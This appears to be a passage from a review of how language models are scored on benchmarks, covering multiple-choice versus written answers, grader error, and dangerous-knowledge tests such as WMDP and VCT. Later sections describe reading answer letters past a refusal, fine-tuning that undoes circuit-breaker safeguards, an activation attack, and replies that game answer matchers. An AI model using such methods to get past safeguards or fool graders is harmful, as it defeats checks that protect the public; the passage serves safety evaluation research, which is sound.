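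Researchers disagree about which method is less reliable. Balepur and colleagues think probability scoring is, because other work has found it more sensitive to prompt changes. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, found the opposite for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it 1,800 MMLU questions after assigning it various identities, such as "a migrant" or "a human". Accuracy had an average standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points when they scored the letters by log-likelihood, and 2.0 when the model wrote its answer.

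Some of that difference may be due to chance, because the sampling setting for the written answers left a little randomness in the choice of tokens. Even if a score barely changes between prompts, it can fail to match what the model writes.

### Small changes to the prompt

Scores in the lettered format still depend on wording, because the question and the options are part of the prompt. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy changes when the prompt changes but the right answer doesn't. They used six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, ARC and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions). The models had to write the letter of their answer, so the results concern the lettered format but don't test likelihood scoring specifically.

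The table shows how far accuracy fell, in points, from the original prompt to the worst variant of each kind, averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
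| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures are for the worst variant in each group, so the typical effect is smaller. The two commercial models, both from 2025, were not clearly more robust to typos than open models. Rewording the question usually mattered much less, except for GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues caution that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and that a language model's rewording may make a question easier by standardising its language. A single change to the prompt altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases.

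They also estimated how much of the variation in a model's answers was due to the prompt. Give each answer a value $Y$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p_i$ be the fraction of prompt variants for which the model gets question $i$ right. With $N$ questions, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i (1 - p_i)$$

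Suppose two models both average 70%. The first always gets the same 70 out of 100 questions right, so all its variance is in the term $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$, which reflects differences between questions. The second gets each question right under 7 of 10 prompts, so all its variance is in the sum, which reflects changes to the prompt. Romanou and colleagues report that the prompt accounted for up to half of the variance for some models. This is an upper limit because they ran each prompt only once and couldn't separate the effect of its wording from randomness in the replies.

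### Recognising an answer instead of producing it

The lettered format changes the task as well as the scoring. The model has to pick the right answer from four options, which may be much easier than producing it. For the earlier question about Earth's core, a model could choose "iron" by ruling out the other three options, even if it would never have produced that answer without the list.

Balepur and colleagues treat choosing an answer and writing one as separate skills, and cite evidence that language models are often inconsistent between them. A model may choose an answer that it would not write, or the reverse, so a letter score is not a reliable upper or lower limit on how often the model could produce the right answer. Education research gives similar reasons for caution, since students can pass multiple-choice questions without fully understanding the material, and they find questions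 without options harder.

Most people who use a language model want it to produce something. Balepur and colleagues estimate that at most about 7% of the requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare answers, while 79% of the tasks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular ranking of open models, were multiple-choice. They don't think multiple choice should be the standard test of knowledge or writing, though they accept that it is a good way to test reading comprehension and the ability to check objective facts.

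### Choosing a format for each kind of model

In 2023, Wiegreffe and colleagues advised scoring answer strings with a correction such as PMI for base models, and scoring letters without a correction for instruction-tuned models. Their own results show exceptions to the rule for base models. On MMLU with eight examples, davinci scored about the same with plain letter scoring (44.1%) as with the question alone and PMI (44.6%).

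Later guidance depends more on how capable the model is. Qian and colleagues favoured scoring answer strings for small models early in training, while the OLMES standard uses the higher of a base model's scores from the two formats. Using the higher score biases results slightly upward. On a test of 1,000 four-option questions, the score of a model that guesses at random has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points in each format. If the errors in the two formats are independent, the higher score will be about 0.8 points above chance on average.

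For instruction-tuned models, evaluators can avoid the first-token problem by having the model write the letter of the answer it chooses. Romanou and colleagues did this with open and commercial models. *BenchMarker* also has models write their choices, citing the brittleness of first-token probabilities.

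## Letting the model write its answer

A model that writes its own answer is free to say "bathtub". Suppose the evaluator samples the reply, drawing each token with the probability that the model gives it. The chance of a right answer is then the total probability of all the right wordings, where $G$ is the equivalence class of the right answer to question $x$:

$$P(\text{right} \mid x) = \sum_{v \in G} P(v \mid x)$$

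The evaluator doesn't need a list of these wordings, because samples will include each one as often as the model favours it.

This holds only if the evaluator samples from the model's probabilities. Many evaluators always take the most probable token, which can bring surface form competition back. In the earlier barking example ("dog" 0.3, "puppy" 0.3, "cat" 0.4), a sampled answer would be right 60% of the time, but a model that always takes the top token would write "cat" every time. Evaluators often choose something in between by setting the temperature, where 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged and 0 always takes the top token. At a temperature of 0.3, the answer would be right about 43% of the time.

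Someone also has to decide whether "jetted tub" counts as a right answer. The measured score is:

$$P(\text{right}) - P(\text{right but rejected}) + P(\text{wrong but accepted})$$

So the model no longer has to match the benchmark's string, but its score still depends on which wordings the grader accepts.

### One question, three success rates

Even with a perfect grader, a written test measures something different from a ranking of options. In a hypothetical example, a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the right answer, counting all its wordings, 0.10 to each of three listed distractors, and a total of 0.40 to unlisted wrong answers.

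| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the four options by class probability | 0.30 against 0.10 | full credit |
| Write one answer | 0.30 | right 30% of the time |
| Write ten answers, at least one right | 1 − 0.70¹⁰ | 97% of the time |

The 97% matters to a user who can check answers. A programmer with good tests can run ten versions of a program and keep one that works. Someone who asks a medical question and acts on the reply can't do this, so the 30% matters to them. The full credit for ranking doesn't measure either person's chance of success, because the ranking ignores the 0.40 probability on unlisted wrong answers.

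A user who can't check the answer could still ask ten times and take the most common one. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) points out that whether this works depends on how the wrong answers split. If the 0.40 is spread over forty different mistakes, the right answer will win the vote given enough samples, but if it is all on one popular misconception, the misconception will win, and more samples will make that more certain.

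*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested three models on 150 questions, taking 16 responses to each question. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer was among the 16 responses 87.7% of the time. A user who could recognise a right answer would therefore score 9.3 percentage points higher than one who took the majority answer. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this kind of shortfall the generation-verification gap. Checking could correct at most 43% of the majority vote's errors, because in the other cases none of the responses was right.

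More samples don't necessarily help a user who can't reliably check the answers. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) varied the number of samples from 100 to 2,000 on a set of competition math problems. Majority voting didn't improve, and choosing the sample that a scoring model rated highest tended to do worse as the number of samples grew.

An evaluator also can't work out the ten-try success rate from a benchmark's average. A model that scores 30% might have a 30% chance on every question, so that ten tries would succeed on 97% of them. Or it might always get only the same 30% of questions right, and ten tries would still give 30%. The evaluator has to sample each question repeatedly to tell which, and hard questions can take many samples. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that success probabilities on difficult items can be extremely small. If the chance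 is 1% per try, ten samples will include no success about 90% of the time, but a user who makes 500 attempts will almost certainly get one.

### Matching replies against an answer key

The simplest grader is exact match, which usually ignores differences in capitalization and punctuation but no others. It would reject "the FBI" if the answer key lists "Federal Bureau of Investigation", an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026).

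When a model writes its own answer, wording can cause a very large scoring error. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), people graded 141 short factual answers from two recent models and judged 115 of them correct, or 82%. Exact match rejected 48 of those 115 and accepted none of the wrong answers, so it would have put accuracy at 48%. That 34-point error compares with a few points for most of the wording errors discussed so far.

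A looser rule accepts any reply that contains the reference answer. On the same replies, this containment rule rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 of the 26 wrong ones, giving a reported score of 70%. It can also wrongly accept a reply that names the right answer in order to reject it, such as "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", an example from *Not One Belief* (2026). A reply that repeats a whole passage passes too, because the passage contains the answer. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) therefore applies containment only to replies below a length limit, and scores the rest by how many words they share with the reference.

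Evaluators can also add acceptable answers to the key, as Janeiro and colleagues did for their trivia tests, but it is hard to think of them all in advance. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests knowledge relevant to early reading, reports that gaps in its answer lists were noticed only because many models kept giving the same valid synonym. In a larger sample of trivia answers, Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of those marked wrong by an existing dataset's labels were factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked right were factually wrong. A match with the key is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

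*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses a grading procedure that suits this pattern. On its search questions, exact match runs first, and a language model then re-grades only the answers that failed to match.

### Grading by a language model

A language model can grade replies with or without a reference answer. Without one, it is given only the question and the reply, so it must be able to answer the question itself. In answer matching, it is also given the reference answer and only has to judge whether the reply means the same thing.

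Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested both against other formats. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions, had models write answers, and compared each way of scoring with a trusted grade for the written answer. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which discounts agreement by chance. If $P_o$ is the fraction of replies on which two graders agree, and $p$ and $q$ are the fractions that each marks correct, then:

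$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2$$

Two graders who each mark 70% of replies correct at random will agree 58% of the time, but their π will be 0, where 1 means perfect agreement.

On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, software can check written answers for mathematical equivalence. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model:

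| Way of scoring | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the reference | 0.72 |
| The model judges each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Answer-string scoring | 0.07 |

A tiny model with the answer key graded much better than a huge one without it. In 85% of the disagreements over ordinary multiple choice, the model got credit for a question it had answered wrongly in writing. The true-or-false version gave about the right total, roughly 50% compared with 52% for answer matching, but it often gave credit on different questions, and the errors cancelled out.

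For questions with answers in ordinary language, Chandak and colleagues graded written replies from four models, 800 to MMLU-Pro (a harder, ten-option version of MMLU) and 792 to GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Two of the researchers graded the replies and kept only the questions that both considered specific enough and thought had a single right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. The larger models that compared replies with a reference answer agreed with a human about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Models that judged replies without the reference were too lenient, and over 80% of the errors by the strongest of them were wrong answers accepted as right.

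Model rankings also changed when the models had to write their answers. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while several open models moved down, including Gemma 3 27B on MMLU-Pro and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA. The choice of matching model hardly affected the ranking. Accuracy on GPQA fell by more than 20% across models, and the best score was 60%. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. Answer matching didn't cost more than multiple choice, since models wrote longer replies when they had options to consider.

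This is convincing evidence that answer matching can replace a person who compares replies with a reference answer, but weaker evidence that the resulting grades are correct. The human graders also compared each reply with the reference answer, so an error in it would affect both their grades and the matcher's. The filtering removed more than half of the questions, including those with several distinct right answers, which are common in open-ended biology tests.

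Feng and colleagues avoided the first problem by having people look up the facts without seeing the answer key. Their 384 gradable answers came from five older systems, including GPT-4 and the original ChatGPT. The last column below shows the result of applying their measured error rates to the invented model that is right 30% of the time.

| Grader | Credit withheld from right answers | Credit given to wrong answers | Reported score if the truth is 30% |
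|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% | 6% |
| Containment | 28% | 6% | 26% |
| BEM, a small model trained to compare answers | 15% | 40% | 53% |
| Language model with the key, right or wrong | 20% | 3% | 26% |
| FactForm | 8% | 7% | 33% |

FactForm, their own method, gives the grading model a factual note along with the key. A separate call to a language model prepares the note from Wikipedia, using only the question. FactForm mostly improves the grading of correct answers that were missing from the key. The error rates would differ on other questions and models, and exact match probably did badly here because chat systems tend to reply in full sentences. Still, changing only the grader moves this hypothetical score from 6% to 53%.

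Models could also learn to write replies that a matcher wrongly marks correct. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) found that vague replies, multiple answers and long replies didn't raise scores, and long replies often lowered them. However, some small matchers marked too many replies correct. Gemma 2 2B gave far higher scores on GPQA Diamond than other matchers did. An evaluator therefore needs to check a grader against human grades before relying on it. *Not One Belief* set a required level of accuracy for its model judge in advance, and the judge failed to reach it, so the main results use containment.

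### Likelihood scores as a substitute for written ones

Hangya and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Chandak and colleagues, since they defend multiple-choice versions of written tests as substitutes that need less compute. The table shows the correlations they found over training for each test and type of substitute. "Plausible" distractors are designed to look right, and "random" ones are answers to other questions.

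| Written test | Multiple choice, plausible distractors | Multiple choice, random distractors | Likelihood of the right answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Trivia | 0.87 | 0.86 | −0.58 |
| Reading comprehension | not tested | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| Programming | 0.86 | 0.86 | −0.19 |

The multiple-choice versions also ranked the models in a similar order to the written tests, with rank correlations between 0.67 and 1.00. A simple regression on the multiple-choice scores from three earlier checkpoints predicted the next written score with an average error of at most 5.4 points. Substituting a different benchmark was riskier. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, followed the written reading score fairly well during a model's training (a correlation of 0.79), but its rank correlation across models was −0.30.

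These findings are compatible with the low agreement that Chandak and colleagues found. A correlation over training measures whether two scores rise together, and scores on almost any reasonable test of ability will rise as a small model improves. It doesn't measure whether the scores are at the same level, so it would be perfect even if the multiple-choice score were 30 points too high at every checkpoint. Scott's π measures whether the two methods give credit on the same questions, and here they mostly didn't. A developer can therefore use a likelihood score to check that training is going well, but not to learn how often the model would write a right answer.

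The scoring method can change which of two models ranks higher. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) reports that OLMo-2-7B slightly outscored Qwen-2.5-3B on MMLU when answers were ranked by likelihood, but Qwen scored higher when both models wrote their answers. The paper suggests that models trained on many questions and answers gain more from writing. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared the two methods on several multiple-choice benchmarks and found that likelihood scoring gave much lower results on all of them.

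Some evidence also supports using the likelihood of the right answer alone. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that this likelihood, divided by the answer's length in bytes, gave a much clearer signal than accuracy on tasks that small models can't yet do, mostly tasks with written answers. But *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) found that the same kind of measure can mislead. Models trained to predict several symbols at once often wrote better code than models trained to predict one, despite assigning lower probability to held-out code. A developer who compared these training methods by likelihood could therefore choose the one that produces worse code.

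### Reasoning before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and answer-string scoring leaves no room for this. If $r$ is a piece of reasoning, the probability of eventually giving answer $a$ is:

$$P_{\text{written}}(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a model gives "408" a probability of only 0.05 directly after "What is 17 × 24?". If it writes correct working 90% of the time and then gives "408" with a probability of 0.99, it will reach the right answer at least 89% of the time. The bare answer's low likelihood isn't caused by its wording, so paraphrasing or PMI scoring can't correct it. Chandak and colleagues suggest that this may be why answer-string scoring did so badly on MATH.

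In Hangya and colleagues' mathematics test, the reference answers included worked solutions, and the likelihood of a whole solution had a correlation of 0.81 with the written score. When they scored only the final number, the correlation fell to 0.13. Including the reasoning helps, but it also makes the wording problem worse, because a solution can be written in far more ways than a number.

Letting a model see the options while it reasons creates the opposite error. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and varied when the models saw the options. Models above about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they wrote answers without seeing any. Working out an answer and then picking the closest option explained only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning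 model was right with the options and wrong without them.

Some of that gap may come from the grader. Raman and colleagues marked the written answers with a rule-based program rather than a language model, and it marked down numbers given with too many digits if the extra digits were wrong. They removed questions whose reference answers the program couldn't grade, but it could still reject a correct paraphrase. The true effect of the options is therefore probably smaller than 30 to 40 points.

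They also had models reason without the options and then choose a letter with no further reasoning. Multiple-choice scores still predicted written performance well when models did all their reasoning before seeing the options. Most reasoning models can't answer in a single token, though, and will start reasoning about the options again. The Qwen3 models were an exception because users can switch off their reasoning for the second step.

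### Refusals and cut-off replies

A written test can also make a model look less able than it is, because most graders give no credit when the model declines to answer. Answer-string scoring avoids this because the evaluator compares the options' probabilities whether or not the model would have refused. In the trial by Feng and colleagues where 82% of answers were correct, people had excluded another 37 replies in which the model abstained. Counting those as failures would lower the score to 65%.

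Abstaining because it doesn't know the answer is different from refusing on safety grounds, but both lower a model's score in the same way. Suppose a model refuses 40% of requests and is right 30% of the time when it answers. Its one-try score is 18%. If it refuses at random, at least one of ten tries will succeed 86% of the time. If it always refuses the same 40% of questions, at least one of ten tries will succeed on only 58% of all questions. Neither figure measures what the model could do if it stopped refusing.

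Length limits have a similar effect. Chandak and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens per reply, which was generous for most models at the time, but a model that is still reasoning at the limit hasn't given an answer to grade. Strict format rules can prevent reasoning altogether. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, models that had to give only a final answer in a fixed format scored lower than models that could reason first.

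Replies that run on also cause grading errors. In *Not One Belief*, Llama 3 8B continued past its answer into a new turn, sometimes with no space between the two. This made the matching rule miss some answers. Cutting the text at the right place changed 9% to 19% of the grades in one part of the study.

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* excludes multiple-choice replies from the score if neither its rules nor a language model can find an answer in them, and reports how many it excluded. This avoids treating a formatting failure as ignorance, but it can make the score too high if the model's replies are hardest to read on the questions it can't answer. The number of excluded replies therefore matters as much as the percentage score.

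## Multiple-choice and written tests of dangerous knowledge

Evaluators face two extra problems when they test dangerous knowledge. They can't publish the most hazardous questions, because the answers could help an attacker, and models may refuse to answer. How evaluators deal with these problems affects what the scores mean.

### Proxy questions in WMDP

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test that researchers now widely use to evaluate safeguards. The test consists of four-option questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the conference version has 3,668. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The project cost more than $200,000.

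The questions cover knowledge that an attacker would need first, that is closely related to the dangerous knowledge, or that is one component of it. For example, a question may be about published methods for studying viruses. None of the questions asks how to make a weapon. Experts flagged questions that seemed too sensitive, and Li and colleagues removed them.

The WMDP Benchmark suggests that its test will be better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. A model with a high score may still be harmless, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

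Li and colleagues use option-letter scoring with no solved examples, so a model that can't connect letters to answers could score about 25% regardless of how much of the tested knowledge it contains.

They used the test to evaluate a method of unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. These are the accuracies, in percent, for two open models:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
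|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after unlearning | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B after unlearning | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

MMLU has the same lettered format as WMDP. Both models could still use letters to answer MMLU's general questions, so trouble with the format can't explain most of the drop on WMDP.

A model might also retain knowledge that no longer shows in its answers. To check for this, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the right option from the unlearned models' internal activations. The classifier did only slightly better than chance.

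They also tested whether the public questions are a fair substitute for more dangerous ones. They had withheld 122 sensitive biology questions from the public set, and both models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, before and after unlearning. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from two models and a score based on 122 questions has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The private questions also have the same format as the public ones, so an error caused by the format would affect both sets.

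Researchers still use WMDP this way. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) proposes a newer unlearning method and measures its success by multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions.

### Reading a letter when the model would refuse

A model may refuse a question that it could answer correctly. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores WMDP questions without generating a reply. It computes the probability that the first token of the reply would be A, B, C or D, and counts the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer, even if the most probable reply overall is a refusal.

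Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 to "I", the start of "I can't help with that", 0.06 to B, the correct answer, and 0.01 to each of the other answer letters. A written test would record a refusal and give no credit, but the toolkit compares only the answer letters, so it records B and gives full credit.

This separates what a model knows from whether it will answer, which matters for models with public weights because users can retrain them to stop refusing. WMDP questions are mild enough that models rarely refuse them, so the rule is mostly a precaution.

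The rule has the usual weaknesses of first-token scoring, but a low score under it is better evidence of ignorance than a low score caused by refusals.

### The same biology questions with and without options

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can prevent a model from learning dangerous biology by removing documents from its training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model's data was unfiltered. For the others, they removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list they had made of 6,178 technical terms.

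The strong filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept those that seemed harmless, which reduced the share removed to 5%.

WMDP's biology section had 1,273 questions, and O'Brien and colleagues found that many of them were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest option would score 46%. Three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when shown the options without the questions. O'Brien and colleagues set aside the 405 questions that all three models got right, as open to shortcuts, which left 868.

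If the three models' guesses had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180 questions. The models evidently used many of the same clues, but some of those clues may have been biological knowledge. In several questions, each option is a full statement about how viruses work, so a model that knows the subject may recognise the most plausible one without seeing the question.

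The results for the filtered models support this. The table shows accuracy in percent with lettered options.

| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| The 405 open to shortcuts | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| The other 868 | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |

(The strong filter's scores on the two groups imply 39.3% overall, so one of its three figures may be slightly wrong.)

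Filtering out biology documents lowered accuracy on the shortcut questions by 24 and 17 points, compared with about 9 points on the rest. If models could answer the shortcut questions from the length and style of the answers alone, filtering should have made little difference. Dropping these questions therefore reduces guessing but also discards some evidence of what models know.

O'Brien and colleagues also made a version for answer-string scoring. They used OpenAI's o3 model to find questions that make sense only when the options are shown, such as those with "all of the above", and removed 197 of them. On the remaining 1,076, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% with length-normalised scoring. They describe the filtered models as performing at random chance.

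They tested six other open models in both formats:

| Model | All questions, letters | The 868 questions, letters | The 1,076 questions, answer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 63.9 | 53.7 | 38.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 66.4 | 56.5 | 45.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.6 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
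| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

Llama scored 26 points lower on answer strings than on letters. Gemma 3 4B led the unfiltered model by 8 to 9 points on letters but had no lead on answer strings. Llama led Tulu by 3 points on letters but trailed it by 3.5 on answer strings.

The columns cover different sets of questions, so not every difference is due to the format. But the answer-string set leaves out only 197 of the 1,273 questions, too few to account for a 26-point drop. Even if Llama had answered all 197 correctly in the lettered format, it would still have scored about 67% on the other 1,076.

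### How much knowledge filtering removed

Filtering lowered scores in both formats, but the amount of knowledge that appeared to remain depended on the format. On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored about 18 points above chance with letters, and the strongly filtered model still scored about 10 points above. With answer strings, the unfiltered model scored 11 points above chance, and the filtered models had no measurable lead over chance. A developer would conclude that filtering had removed about half of the measured knowledge if they used only letters, or all of it if they used only answer strings.

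The format also affected which safeguard looked best. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores than filtering when the test scored answer letters, but slightly higher scores when it scored answer strings.

One explanation is that filtered models know almost nothing about the subject but can still use shortcuts when they see the options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect something like this because of an attack that altered the models' internal activations to draw out right answers. The attack was surprisingly effective when the test scored answer letters but not when it scored answer strings, so they suggest that it taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

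Another explanation is that answer-string scoring understates the models' knowledge because of how WMDP words its answers. In one example, the right answer is a protein's name followed by the full Latin name of the bacterium that makes it. A model might be able to identify the protein and still give the whole phrase a low probability.

Filtering could make this problem worse. O'Brien and colleagues took their list of blocked terms from 24,453 biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected when they created WMDP. The question writers had drawn on papers of this kind, so the filter was especially likely to remove documents containing the test's vocabulary. A filtered model could then learn a fact in plain language but assign a low probability to the technical phrase, much as the back-translated model in the ParaEval experiments assigned a low probability to "getting a vaccination".

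Four other results suggest that wording is not the main reason for the filtered models' low scores:

- Their scores also fell with letters, where the model doesn't have to predict any technical terms.
- Practice with the format didn't help them catch up. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on almost 99,000 harmless multiple-choice items. Both improved by about 2 points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points.
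- The filtered models did well on a separate set of 1,000 biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they could handle the vocabulary and the format once they had the facts.
- The filtered models resisted further training on about 300 million tokens from the same biology papers, which should have made the vocabulary familiar.

Together, these results make it likely that the filtered models have much less dangerous knowledge than the unfiltered ones. It is still unclear whether answer-string accuracy at chance means that they have none. An evaluator could test this by writing several wordings of every option in the 1,076 questions and rescoring the filtered and unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues have released the models, so outsiders could run this test.

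Janeiro and colleagues measured the effect of rewording answers on tests of harmless knowledge, so their figures may not apply to WMDP. The effect could be larger on WMDP, because a virus or a gene often has a formal name, an abbreviation and an older name. It could be smaller if specialists nearly always use the same term.

A low score in both formats still doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Circuit breaking and filtering gave similar scores at first, but ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, with no biological purpose, quickly undid circuit breaking and left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Testing the models only before this fine-tuning would have missed the difference.

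### Marking every true statement

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. In its recommended format, each question has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. This makes it much harder to guess correctly than on a question with four options.

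If a model decides on each of $n$ statements by tossing a coin, its chance of full credit is $2^{-n}$. If it judges each statement correctly with probability $q$, and its errors are independent, its chance is $q^n$:

| Number of statements | Guessing | Right on 80% of statements | Right on 90% of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3% | 41% | 66% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 21% | 48% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 35% |

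Guessing therefore adds very little to a VCT score. A score of 52% on a four-option test could come from knowing 36% of the answers and guessing the rest, but the same score on VCT has to come almost entirely from knowledge.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for Beam, the company's first open-weight model, and 12 other open-weight models. Reflection AI ran each model three times on the 107 questions, out of 279, that don't need images.

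| Model or group | Score on the text questions |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 56.4% |
| Inkling 1T | 55.5% |
| Beam | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.5% |
| Human experts | 21.1% |

The differences between these models are too small to rank them reliably, since a score of about 50% on 107 questions has a standard error of nearly 5 points. Their lead over the experts is much too large to be due to chance.

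All-or-nothing marking makes Beam's lead over the experts look larger than it would on individual statements. If every question had seven statements and errors were independent, the experts' 21.1% would correspond to judging 80% of statements correctly, and Beam's 52% to judging 91% correctly. An 11-point difference per statement becomes a 31-point difference in the score. Both ways of scoring are legitimate, but a cutoff set at some distance above the experts' score would depend heavily on which one the evaluator used.

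Wording can still matter in this format, because a model can lose the whole mark over a single ambiguous statement. The form of the reply matters too. The answer format in the instructions was "ANSWER:" followed by a placeholder for the letters, and the placeholder began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, so the marking software treated their answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign before marking to avoid underestimating those models.

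### Written questions and design tasks

Reflection AI ran two other biology tests in the same format as VCT and one with written answers. The written test, World-Class Biology, has 96 questions about research problems. Three language models grade each reply against an expert-written explanation and list of requirements, and the majority decides the grade.

| Test | Format | Beam | Highest-scoring model | Human reference |
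|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Select all true statements | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 33% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Select all true statements | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 21.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Select all true statements | 61% | 61% (Beam) | 31% |
| World-Class Biology | Written answer | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 14% |

The human baselines differ. The figures for molecular biology and human pathogens are above the median score of experts who answered questions in their own fields, while the figure for the written test is above the average score of biologists with PhDs.

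Beam also scored well above the human reference on the written test, so the models' lead over people isn't limited to tests that show the possible answers. But the written questions cover different material and are meant to be very difficult, so it's unclear how much of the drop in scores is due to the format. Measuring that requires asking the same questions in both formats, as Chandak and colleagues did with GPQA, which includes biology.

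All three grading models were among the 13 models that Reflection AI tested, so some of them graded their own answers. The majority rule limits this problem, but it doesn't prevent models from favouring answers that resemble their own.

Refusals made only a small difference to Beam's score on the written questions. It refused 4.9% of them, and leaving these out raises its accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8%. The effect would probably be much larger with openly dangerous questions, because Beam refused 64.6% of a separate set of high-risk requests. If a model that would otherwise get 40% of answers right refused that often, it would score only about 14%, the same as the human expert reference for World-Class Biology.

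Good scores on questions also didn't guarantee good results on longer tasks. Reflection AI gave the models two kinds of computer-based DNA design task, with ten sequences for each. Beam had tied for third on VCT and come first on the human pathogen test, but it came eleventh of 13 on both design tasks.

On one task, software checked whether the designs met a set of technical rules, and Beam passed in 82% of its completed attempts. Given three attempts, 11 of the 13 models solved all ten problems at least once. Question scores clearly didn't reliably predict the models' ranking on these problems, though a ranking from ten problems is imprecise. Nobody made the DNA, so these results don't show whether the designs would work in a laboratory.

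### Novices with and without models in a laboratory

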